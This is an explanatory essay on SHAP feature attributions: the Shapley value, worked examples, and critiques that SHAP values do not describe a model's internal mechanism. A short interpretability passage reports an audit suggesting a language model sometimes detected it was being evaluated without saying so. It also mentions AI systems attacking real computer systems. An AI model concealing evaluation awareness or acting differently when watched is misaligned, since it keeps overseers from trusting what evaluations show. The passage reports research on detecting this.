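# SHAP values read as mechanistic explanations: the mathematical and usability critiques

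## What a SHAP value is and what it was designed to do

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income, a number for its part in that prediction. Methods that do this are called feature attribution methods. SHAP's numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method under that name in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among the players.

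A linear model with a handful of inputs hardly needs explaining, since anyone can read its coefficients. Large ensembles of decision trees and deep neural networks are often more accurate, but even experts struggle to interpret them, and a doctor who has to act on a prediction may want reasons for it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, open with an example of such reasons. A model gives a passenger on the Titanic a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers overall. In the attribution, only being a woman raised her chance, while travelling third class lowered it and being an adult lowered it slightly. This model was simple enough that its prediction already split into a contribution from each input. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted the same kind of explanation for any model, and they used Shapley's rule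 to produce it.

### Dividing a joint payoff

Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, starts from a gap in game theory, which assumed that players can value every prospect a game might bring them but had no way to value the prospect of having to play a game. In the games he considered, players form coalitions, and each possible coalition has a known worth. Shapley asked how much of the total each player should expect if everybody joins.

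Shapley's solution pays each player the average of what they add to the group across every possible order of arrival. Suppose two plumbers turn up for a job that either could do alone. Whoever arrives first adds the whole fee and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each plumber half. Using only the actual order of arrival would give the whole fee to whoever came first. Paying each plumber what the group would lose without them would give both nothing, because the other could still do the job. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

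Write v(S) for the worth of a coalition S in a game with n players. The Shapley value of player i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of its members. The second bracket is what player i adds on joining S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players who come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

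This average is the only rule that meets four conditions, usually called axioms:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the worth of the whole group. (Game theorists say "efficiency".)
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the separate ones.

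Shapley's own list, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Shapley value*, gives it, has three entries, because he folded the dummy condition into completeness.

Only one rule satisfies all the conditions because any game is a sum of simple games, one for each coalition T. Each simple game has a fixed value, possibly negative, when all the members of T are present, and zero otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and completeness requires those shares to add up to the fixed value. Additivity then requires each player's share in the full game to be the sum of its shares in the simple games. Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive their method in this way. They call each coalition's own surplus an interaction, split every interaction equally among the features involved, and prove that the result is the Shapley value.

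Additivity is the axiom least clearly about fairness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, observe that the sum of two games has no especially meaningful interpretation, and that without additivity the remaining axioms don't determine a unique solution. For example, an equal split among all players who are not dummies also satisfies the other three.

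### From players to features

SHAP applies this rule to a prediction by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. A coalition is now a subset S of features whose values are treated as known, and the value function v(S) must give an output for each subset. The tutorial *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) defines v(S) as the prediction when the model uses only the features in S. Most trained models can't run on a subset because they need a value for every feature. In practice, the software fills in the missing features with values from a background dataset, runs the model many times and averages the outputs. It can draw those values without regard to the known features (an interventional value function) or from their distribution given the known features (a conditional value function). The two agree when the features are independent.

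Suppose a model computes f = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent features with averages of 1 and 2. The case to explain has a = 3 and b = 4. Because the model is linear, averaging over the background data gives the same result as substituting the features' averages into the formula.

| Features known | Calculation | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2×1 + 3×2 | 8 |
| a only | 2×3 + 3×2 | 12 |
| b only | 2×1 + 3×4 | 14 |
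| a and b | 2×3 + 3×4 | 18 |

The prediction is 18 and the average prediction is 8, so there are 10 units to share out. If a arrives first, it takes the output from 8 to 12 and adds 4; b then adds 6. If b arrives first, it takes the output from 8 to 14 and adds 6; a then adds 4. The SHAP values are therefore 4 for a and 6 for b, and they sum to 10, as completeness requires. (The equal split that additivity rules out would have given 5 to each.)

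The order of arrival made no difference here because it never matters in a linear model with independent features. In such a model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 here. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, call this quantity by an older name, situational importance, and give an example with a negative coefficient. For the model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features averaging zero, the case x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3 gets contributions of 1 and −1.

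In this setting the SHAP value has a clear meaning, but it is not the coefficient. A feature at its average gets a SHAP value of zero, however steeply the model responds to it. Anyone who knows the feature's value and its average can usually recover the coefficient by dividing the SHAP value by the difference between them, as in 4 / (3 − 1) = 2.

### From regression to single predictions

Statisticians began using the Shapley value to deal with correlated predictors. When predictors in a regression are correlated, the coefficients become unreliable, and a useful predictor can even appear to contribute negatively to the fit. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, instead used the Shapley value to divide credit for the fit among the predictors. The payoff in their game is the share of the variation in the data that the regression accounts for, so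 the resulting values rank predictors across the whole dataset, not for individual predictions.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the model's output for a single case as the payoff. Earlier general-purpose methods had changed one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed, which fails when either of two features is enough on its own. For example, if a model outputs 1 when either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, hiding just one of them leaves the output at 1. One-at-a-time methods therefore give neither input any importance.

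Štrumbelj and Kononenko work through the same case using all the coalitions. With both inputs hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected output is 3/4. Once either input is known to be 1, the output is certain to be 1, a gain of 1/4, and learning the other input adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/8, and the two shares add up to the full gain of 1/4. Considering all the coalitions therefore matters when a model is not linear.

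In their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko also tested whether the contributions help people predict a model's output. They gave 122 computer science students seven worked cases with the model's outputs and had them predict the output in four new cases using pencil and paper, with and without the contributions. Prediction errors ranked lower with the contributions in every group. This is good evidence that people can learn something about a model from such numbers, but the conditions were favourable. In one of the two tasks, crickets' chirping rate was a linear function of temperature, with humidity and the insect's length as distractions. The contributions of both distractions were zero in every worked case, and temperature's contribution rose by about 7.5 chirps per degree, so a careful student could work out the whole rule from the sheet. Among the first-year students, who made up most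 of the sample, the benefit was smaller on the other task, which involved a type and an amount of insecticide.

### LIME, and what Lundberg and Lee set out to unify

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a different approach, LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs near the case in question. To explain how a classifier labels a piece of text, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear model that uses only a few words. The weights of those words are the explanation. In one demonstration, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples,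 99% of them in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues required above all that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the case, and they warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even there.

Lundberg and Lee were concerned that the number of such methods was growing and that there was no principle for choosing between them. They sketched an answer in a short 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, and developed it in the 2017 paper. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same form: a base value plus one number for each feature present. They then set out three properties for explanations of this form. Local accuracy is the same property as completeness. Missingness means that any feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency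 means that if a feature adds at least as much to the output of model A as to that of model B, whichever other features are present, then its attribution in A must be at least as high as in B.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one explanation of this form has all three properties, and its numbers are the Shapley values. The proof rests on a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, who had characterised the Shapley value using a condition much like consistency instead of additivity. The result has two limits that matter for how people later interpreted it. First, the theorem takes the value function as given, so it determines how to divide the payoffs in a table like the one above, but not how to fill in the table. Second, consistency constrains how an attribution changes when one model replaces another, but not how the output changes when a feature's value changes.

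For the value function they chose the expected output given the known features, and they named the resulting numbers SHAP values. The base value is then the average prediction. (Their formula for linear models prints the model's constant term there instead. In the example above the constant is zero, and the parts would add up to 10 when the prediction is 18.)

They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure yields Shapley values if one changes the weights on the altered copies, a result that became the basis of the estimation method KernelSHAP. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. The new weights are symmetric, so a copy with all but one feature removed counts exactly as much as a copy with only one removed. The resulting fit divides the gap fairly, but it is no longer local in LIME's sense.

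Lundberg and Lee had only slight evidence from users. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to assign credit for the output of a simple model. Thirty people considered a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, the symptom counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, 1. Another 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0, where the profit equalled the highest score. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In both cases, the most common human answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks.

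This shows that people who already understand a small model divide credit roughly as Shapley would. It tests the fairness rule without requiring anyone to learn about an unfamiliar model from the values. A conference referee, in a report published by NIPS (2017), called the claim of superiority contentious and thought the two cases had been picked to favour SHAP. The referee's counterexample was a pattern detector in a neural network that outputs zero because nothing in the image matches. A person might give every pixel zero credit, while SHAP could give some pixels positive values and others negative ones. In a revised version of the report, the referee said that changes to the paper had met their concerns.

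Another experiment came closer to testing how a model responds to changes in its input. Lundberg and Lee took a network that reads handwritten digits and, for each attribution method, blanked out the 20% of pixels in images of an 8 that the method rated most useful for turning the 8 into a 3. They report that, over 20 random images, methods that approximate SHAP values more closely did better. The sample is small, and the test removes many pixels together, so it cannot confirm the value assigned to any single pixel.

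### One question answered, three left open

A SHAP value is the part of the gap between a model's prediction and its average prediction that is attributed to one feature. Kumar and colleagues phrase the question it answers as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction, and they add that no actual case need have that average as its output. People usually want more from an explanation than an answer to this narrow question, and Lundberg and Lee's introduction encourages them to expect more by saying that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "supports understanding of the process being modeled". Their theorem does not address whether SHAP values provide that understanding.

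A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal parts and steps that produce a model's output, and it lets readers predict what will happen if someone alters those parts. Štrumbelj and Kononenko acknowledged that their method does not explain models this way. They wrote that a technique that applies to every model has to treat each one as a black box and is "restricted to changing the inputs and observing the changes in the output".

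A borrower turned down by a bank will care more about counterfactual model behaviour, meaning what the model would output if an input were different. The borrower wants recourse, a change in their own circumstances that would reverse the decision. In the linear example, dividing the SHAP value of 4 by the distance from the average gives 2, which is how much the output rises with each extra unit of a. This calculation works only because the model is linear in a. Kumar and colleagues note that Shapley-based methods, unlike methods built to find recourse, are not explicitly designed to tell people what to change.

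Doctors and policymakers often want to know what causes an outcome, and even a perfect account of the model can mislead them about that. If we reverse the cricket task and train a model to predict the temperature from the chirping, the chirp count will get a large positive SHAP value on a warm night. That value is correct, because the model relies on the chirp count, but silencing the crickets would not cool the air. Features can also receive attributions when the data contain no real pattern. In one of the 2010 experiments, a classifier had overfitted data whose features were pure noise, and the method still assigned contributions to those features. As Štrumbelj and Kononenko put it, the method explains what the model has learned, whether or not that knowledge is correct.

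## Why a SHAP value does not describe a model's internal workings

Philosophers of science developed their accounts of what an explanation of inner workings should contain mainly by studying biology. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a start state to an end state. In their example, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that cross the gap between them, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. This description includes the things involved and what each of them does, in order. If biologists know that A leads to B but can't say what A does to bring B about, their explanation has a gap. Machamer and colleagues accept that general statements linking inputs to outputs help describe a mechanism, but they call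 a description that leaves out the activities "artificial and impoverished".

The philosopher James Woodward's 2002 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), requires an account of a mechanism to describe organised parts and give a rule for each part's behaviour that still holds when someone intervenes. It must be possible to change one part's rule without changing the others, and the account must show how the output will vary if someone alters a part or its input. A looser definition, now widely used, doesn't require the parts to be separately changeable. It still requires organisation, which distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate, whose properties are simple sums of the properties of its parts. SHAP presents every prediction as a sum of shares, whether or not the model computed it by addition.

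AI researchers use the word in much the same way. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside transformers, the networks behind most language models, and compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program (quoted by the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters, 2026, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, connect this work to the philosophy. They argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by finding the working parts a network forms during training and working out how they together produce its behaviour.

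A mechanistic explanation must name a model's internal parts and predict the effect of changing them. SHAP can be tested against these two requirements.

### Three programs with the same SHAP values

SHAP values fail both parts of the test because of how Lundberg and Lee defined them. The formula uses the model only through v(S), which is an average of the model's outputs on various inputs. If two models give the same output for every input, they have the same v(S) for every coalition and therefore the same SHAP values, however different they are inside.

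There are at least three ways to write a program that returns the larger of two digits, a and b. One version compares a with b and returns whichever is larger. Another calculates (a + b + |a − b|)/2, where |a − b| is the gap between the digits. A third looks up the answer in a table of all 100 pairs of digits.

Let a = 8 and b = 6, and let the background data be the four pairs in which each digit is either 2 or 6. The average output over those pairs is (2 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 5. If only a is known, the output is 8 whichever background value b takes. If only b is known, the output is 6. So a adds 3 if it is revealed first and 2 if it is revealed second, while b adds 1 or 0. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b, which add up to 8 − 5 = 3. The calculation is the same for all three programs.

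The programs behave differently once someone changes their insides:

| Program | How it gets 8 from 8 and 6 | Internal change | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | finds that 8 > 6 and returns 8 | reverse the comparison | 6 |
| Formula | (8 + 6 + 2)/2 | set the gap to zero | 7 |
| Lookup table | reads the entry for (8, 6) | overwrite that entry with 0 | 0 |

The changes also have different effects on other inputs. The altered comparison returns the smaller digit of every pair, the altered formula returns the average, and the altered table still gives the correct answer for the other 99 pairs. Nobody could predict these effects from the numbers 2.5 and 0.5.

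The calculation doesn't depend on the whole function. It runs the program on only six different pairs, so a lookup table with nonsense in its other 94 entries would get the same SHAP values for this case. Conversely, models that agree on all real data can get different SHAP values, because the calculation also runs them on artificial inputs. One software shortcut for decision trees uses a tree's own branches to fill in absent features, so the tree's internal structure can affect the SHAP values, but the values still don't describe that structure.

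*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of limit with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, someone who can only type in digits and read the answers cannot tell the three programs apart.

SHAP ignores a model's internals, so it can explain a decision tree and a neural network in the same terms. Kästner and Crook show why this omission matters in practice, using the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers found that they could fool CLIP by sticking a written label on an object, so that it could identify an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. An attribution method might well highlight the label, which would be correct and useful to know, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label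 instead of the fruit. The same researchers also found neurons inside CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict. Kästner and Crook criticize LIME and explanations that list changes to the input, but their criticism applies equally to SHAP.

### Working on the parts directly

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability record a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. They then overwrite some of the activations and observe how the output changes. Replacing them with zero or an average is called ablation, and replacing them with activations from a run on another input is called activation patching. The researchers are often looking for a circuit, a connected group of units that does a particular job.

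Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues generated an image for each neuron in the first five layers that made it respond as strongly as possible, and used these images to sort the neurons into families. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors towards the input. Early neurons pick out small edge-like patterns, later ones build lines and rough curves from these, and the curve detectors combine those. To check whether the detectors were instead recognising particular curved objects, the team also tested them on synthetic curves and found that fill and colour made no difference to the response.

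Finally, one of the researchers built a copy, setting the connection weights by hand to match the team's account of the circuit. The copy responded to test images much as the original did. This is strong evidence for the account, because a wrong one would probably have produced a copy that behaved differently. SHAP values could not guide someone in building such a copy, because all programs that compute the same function have the same SHAP values.

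In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study single neurons in language models. As text passes through such a model, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each neuron they study always adds the same vector, or pattern of numbers, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires, so researchers can describe a neuron by what activates it and what it adds.

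Shone and Dunlap first choose a neuron for a purpose by looking at the passages that make it fire most and at automated descriptions of it. They also use the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. They then steer the model by adding the neuron's vector to its activations, and check whether its behaviour changes. The chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as methods that need training. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

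This passes the test on a small scale, because it identifies an internal part and predicts the effect of adding to that part's contribution. It explains far less than the whole model.

### Shapley values for internal parts, and the troubles that remain

Shapley's theorem doesn't require the players to be inputs. In the formula program, they could be two internal quantities, the sum a + b and the gap |a − b|, with v(S) as the output when the program sets the quantities outside S to zero. For inputs 8 and 6, the sum then contributes 7 and the gap contributes 1. These Shapley values describe internal parts of the program, and they correctly predict that removing the gap will lower the output from 8 to 7. The prediction is exact because the program simply adds the two parts. If the parts interacted, a Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which parts are added, might not match the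 effect of any single removal. The comparison program computes neither quantity, so this analysis would distinguish the two programs, whereas SHAP on their inputs does not. SHAP therefore fails to describe internals because of Lundberg and Lee's choice of players, not because of Shapley's rule for dividing the payoff.

Intervening inside the model has its own problems. If the analyst replaces the gap with its average over the background pairs instead of with zero, the gap's contribution falls from 1 to 0, because that average is 2 and the gap between 8 and 6 is also 2. Zero is an odd replacement anyway, since two different digits never have a gap of zero. People who ablate parts of real networks face the same problems, because their results depend on what replaces the missing part, and the replacement may leave the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

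Even a well-chosen intervention supports weaker conclusions than researchers often want to draw. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose that certain activations tend to occur when a language model refuses a harmful request. This association shows only that the activations can be used to predict refusals. If changing the activations produces more refusals, researchers can use them to control refusal under the conditions tested, but other pathways might work equally well, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on one particular prompt if a part of the model had been different, and it needs further assumptions about what stays fixed.

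Several circuits can account for the same behaviour. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. These networks re-express a model's activations as a small number of active "features" that people hope to interpret. Many sets of features can fit the activations almost equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that the model uses those features.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supports. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. They also assigned claims to rungs partly by their verbs, such as "encodes", so the figure mostly measures wording. Still, researchers with internal access can rule out explanations that input-output evidence cannot. Someone who set |a − b| to zero and saw the output drop to 7 would know that the program was not using the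 lookup table.

Some leading teams no longer treat complete explanations as their main goal. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to investigate actual misbehaviour, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems.

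Some of the newer tools don't describe a mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the text suggested that the model had sometimes detected that it was being evaluated without stating this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. Such a description can reveal what information an activation carries, but finding out what the model does with that information takes a further experiment.

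Cammarata is more hopeful about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers gave up too early on reading networks neuron by neuron. He worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the units counted have one main function and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. testingthewaters adds that nobody knows whether the techniques carry over to commercial models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably does.

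### SHAP as an idealisation

A defender of SHAP can accept all this and reply that a good explanation may leave out the mechanism on purpose. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions have almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and ignoring them makes that relation easier to see. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports an argument by Fleisher that feature attribution idealises machine-learning models in the same way, simplifying them and picking out the features that made the difference to a decision.

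But some simplifications mislead. Sullivan's example is a 2021 nitrogen pollution model from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, RIVM assumed that pollution from roads spread only 5 km, while pollution from farms could travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the assumption later had to be dropped.

One of Sullivan's tests for a good idealisation is whether the simplified model gives the same outputs as the original. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best attribution method came close to 85% agreement, with LIME often lower. This test suits LIME better than SHAP, because LIME fits a substitute model that makes its own predictions. SHAP values reproduce the output only for the case they explain, where completeness guarantees a perfect match. Sullivan also considers the test too weak, since people usually want the reasons for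 the model's decision, and a substitute could match the outputs for other reasons. The three programs for finding the larger digit, for example, always give the same outputs but reach them in different ways.

A stricter test is whether the explanation identifies the smallest set of features that still yields the decision. Removing every feature it marks as irrelevant should then leave the decision unchanged. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests this directly, but cites work by Slack and colleagues, who hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. In the digit example, a alone is enough, because once a is known to be 8, the output stays at 8 whichever background value replaces b. SHAP still gives b a share of 0.5 because b contributes to the output when it is added before a. That may be a fair way to divide credit, but it does not isolate the feature that made the difference.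 Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP both risk failing as idealisations.

Sullivan asks researchers to settle the purpose of an explanation before judging it, and the defence of SHAP depends on that purpose. Someone who wants to divide credit for the rise from 5 to 8 between a and b can ignore which program is running, but an engineer who plans to edit the program needs to know, because the edit could change the output to 6, 7 or 0 depending on the version. Physicists who use the gas law generally know where it stops being accurate, but many people who receive explanations of AI decisions know little about machine learning. Sullivan therefore wants researchers to check whether users understand an explanation's purpose and limits.

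## What averaging over all coalitions hides

A model with ten features has 1,024 coalitions, and the value function v(S) assigns a number to each. SHAP reduces those 1,024 numbers to ten, plus the average prediction. That may be enough to divide credit, but it drops most of the information in v(S), including how much one feature's effect depends on the others. The choice of value function causes separate problems when features are correlated. If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional value functions agree, so any loss must come from the averaging.

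### A product of two features

Suppose a model computes f = a × b, where a and b are independent and both average zero. For the input a = 3 and b = 4, the prediction is 12. If only a is known, the average output is 3 × 0 = 0. If only b is known, it is 0 × 4 = 0, and if neither is known, it is also 0. Whichever feature is added second therefore contributes the whole 12, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 6.

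The SHAP values would also be 6 and 6 if a were 1 and b were 12, or if a were 0.01 and b were 1,200. But the model doesn't respond equally to the two features. Raising a from 3 to 4 adds 4 to the output, while raising b from 4 to 5 adds 3. Kumar and colleagues show that the same tie occurs with any number of features. In a product of d independent features that each average zero, v(S) stays at zero until the last feature is added. Each feature is last in 1/d of the orders, so each gets f(x)/d, whatever its value.

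Dividing the credit 6 and 6 is hard to fault here, since neither feature adds anything without the other. The division becomes misleading when someone takes it to mean that the output is equally sensitive to both features.

The exact tie depends on the averages being zero. If a averages 1 and b averages 2, the four values of v(S) are 2 with nothing known, 6 with a, 4 with b and 12 with both. The SHAP values are then 6 for a and 4 for b. Alone, a raises the output by 4 and b by 2. Together they raise it by 10, and SHAP splits the remaining 4, which neither feature produces alone, equally between them.

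Nobody could recover that breakdown from the SHAP values of 6 and 4. The linear model 3a + 2b − 5 has the same prediction in this case, the same average prediction and the same SHAP values as the product, but no joint effect. If a rose to 10, the linear model would output 33 and the product 40.

### The contested axiom

Additivity links how the payoff is divided in one game to how it is divided in another. Without it, other rules, such as equal shares for all players who are not dummies, also satisfy the remaining axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the dummy condition.

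Adding games together is sometimes meaningful in machine learning. A boosted ensemble sums the outputs of many decision trees, so by additivity its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values. A linear model is a sum of one-feature models, so additivity gives each feature the whole effect of its own term. Kumar and colleagues accept that the axiom seems necessary for linear models, because splitting credit equally would ignore the size of each active feature's coefficient.

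A model that multiplies its features can't be written as a sum of one-feature models. In the example with a prediction of 12, completeness and symmetry alone fix the shares at 6 and 6, which is also what the equal-shares rule gives. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, for someone who wants to know which change would move the output most, SHAP values are as uninformative about such a model as equal shares would be about a linear one.

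Rejecting additivity doesn't rule out the Shapley value, however, because Young's theorem gives the same rule without assuming additivity. A critic has to ask whether this kind of game suits the purpose at all. Verdinelli and Wasserman raise that question about variable importance in statistical models in *Feature Importance* (2023). They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, and they see no clear reason for the axioms to refer to every submodel or for importance to be additive when features interact.

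A SHAP value of 7.2 assigns the feature 7.2 units, in the model's output, of the gap between this prediction and the average. But the value need not match the result of any single experiment on the model. In the product example, revealing a feature adds either 0 or 12, though its SHAP value is 6.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, note that when the payoff is the share of the output's variance that a set of features explains, the Shapley values can be read as percentages of that variance. They find the meaning unclear only for single predictions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) therefore goes too far for some uses of Shapley values when it repeats the complaint that their magnitudes correspond to nothing tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance.

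### Contributions that cancel

Learning a feature's value can move a model's expected output up or down, whereas game theorists usually assume that a new member never makes a coalition worth less. Amoukou and Brunel point out that a feature's positive and negative contributions can therefore cancel, leaving an influential feature with a SHAP value at or near zero.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), found a case of this in a small decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For a light reading of 320 at hour 10, the value function is:

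| Features known | Average predicted probability of occupancy |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 |
| light only | 0.40 |
| hour only | 0.25 |
| both | 0.01 |

Revealing light first adds 0.16 to the prediction and revealing it second subtracts 0.24, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.04. The hour's is −0.19. Anyone ranking the features by the size of these values would think light hardly mattered, although revealing it changes the prediction a lot in either order.

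Their other example is deliberately artificial. An admissions model scores applicants as g + d − 2dg, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 or −1 for two departments, and admits anyone who scores above zero. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, each of the woman's features raises her score by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so her gender and department both get SHAP values of zero.

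SHAP's result in the admissions case can be defended on technical grounds, since the woman's score equals the average and there is no gap to divide among the features. That defense doesn't help an auditor looking for discrimination, and it doesn't apply to the office, where the prediction is 0.23 below the average.

Averaging can also give credit to features that don't affect the model's output in the case being explained. One of Amoukou and Brunel's examples has a switch, x₆. The model outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or less, and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. All the features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When x₆ is negative, x₃ and x₄ don't affect the output. But in half of the orders in which features can be added, x₃ comes before x₆, while x₆ is still equally likely to be positive or negative, and adds half its value. In the other half it adds nothing. Its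 SHAP value is therefore x₃/4, and the same reasoning gives x₁ a SHAP value of 3x₁/4. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.8, the inactive x₃ gets 0.20 and the active x₁ gets 0.15.

Amoukou and Brunel tested SHAP, LIME and their own method, R-LOCO, on this model and two more complicated ones. R-LOCO measures how much worse the predictions become without each feature, groups cases with similar losses, and gives every case its group's average loss. They measured what share of the truly active features each method ranked at the top. For the three models in order, the shares were 41%, 30% and 44% for SHAP, 53%, 43% and 44% for LIME, and 97%, 86% and 67% for R-LOCO.

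The 41% is hard to reconcile with the formulas for the first model. An active feature gets three times as much credit as an idle one of the same size, so exact SHAP values should identify about 80% of the active features when the switch is left out of the ranking. Idle features certainly get some credit, because that follows from the definition of a SHAP value, but how often this reverses a ranking is less certain than the experiment suggests.

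Amoukou and Brunel point out that R-LOCO has its own weakness. If a model outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, the losses look the same for both groups, so R-LOCO can't separate them unless it also records the direction of each change.

### Choosing which features to keep

Some practitioners use Shapley values to decide which features a model needs. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the axioms can work against this goal. In one of their examples, three passengers share a taxi and have Shapley values of 1, 3 and 6. Fares of 3, 7 and 10 to three homes along the same road produce those values, because all three passengers split the first 3, the two who travel further split the next 4, and the last passenger pays the final 3 alone.

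This is a sensible way to split a fare, but suppose the passengers are features and the payoff is the accuracy a set of features achieves. The third feature achieves the full 10 alone, so anyone who wants the smallest good set should keep only that feature. The Shapley value still gives the two redundant features 4 of the 10 units together, because under completeness and symmetry they receive credit for what they could have contributed in its absence.

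Another property of the Shapley value, balanced contributions, makes the shares a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature. For any two features, removing either one changes the other's share by the same amount. In the taxi game, removing the second feature raises the third's share from 6 to 8.5, and removing the third raises the second's from 3 to 5.5. Both shares rise by 2.5, even though removing the third feature lowers accuracy by 3 units and removing the second doesn't change it.

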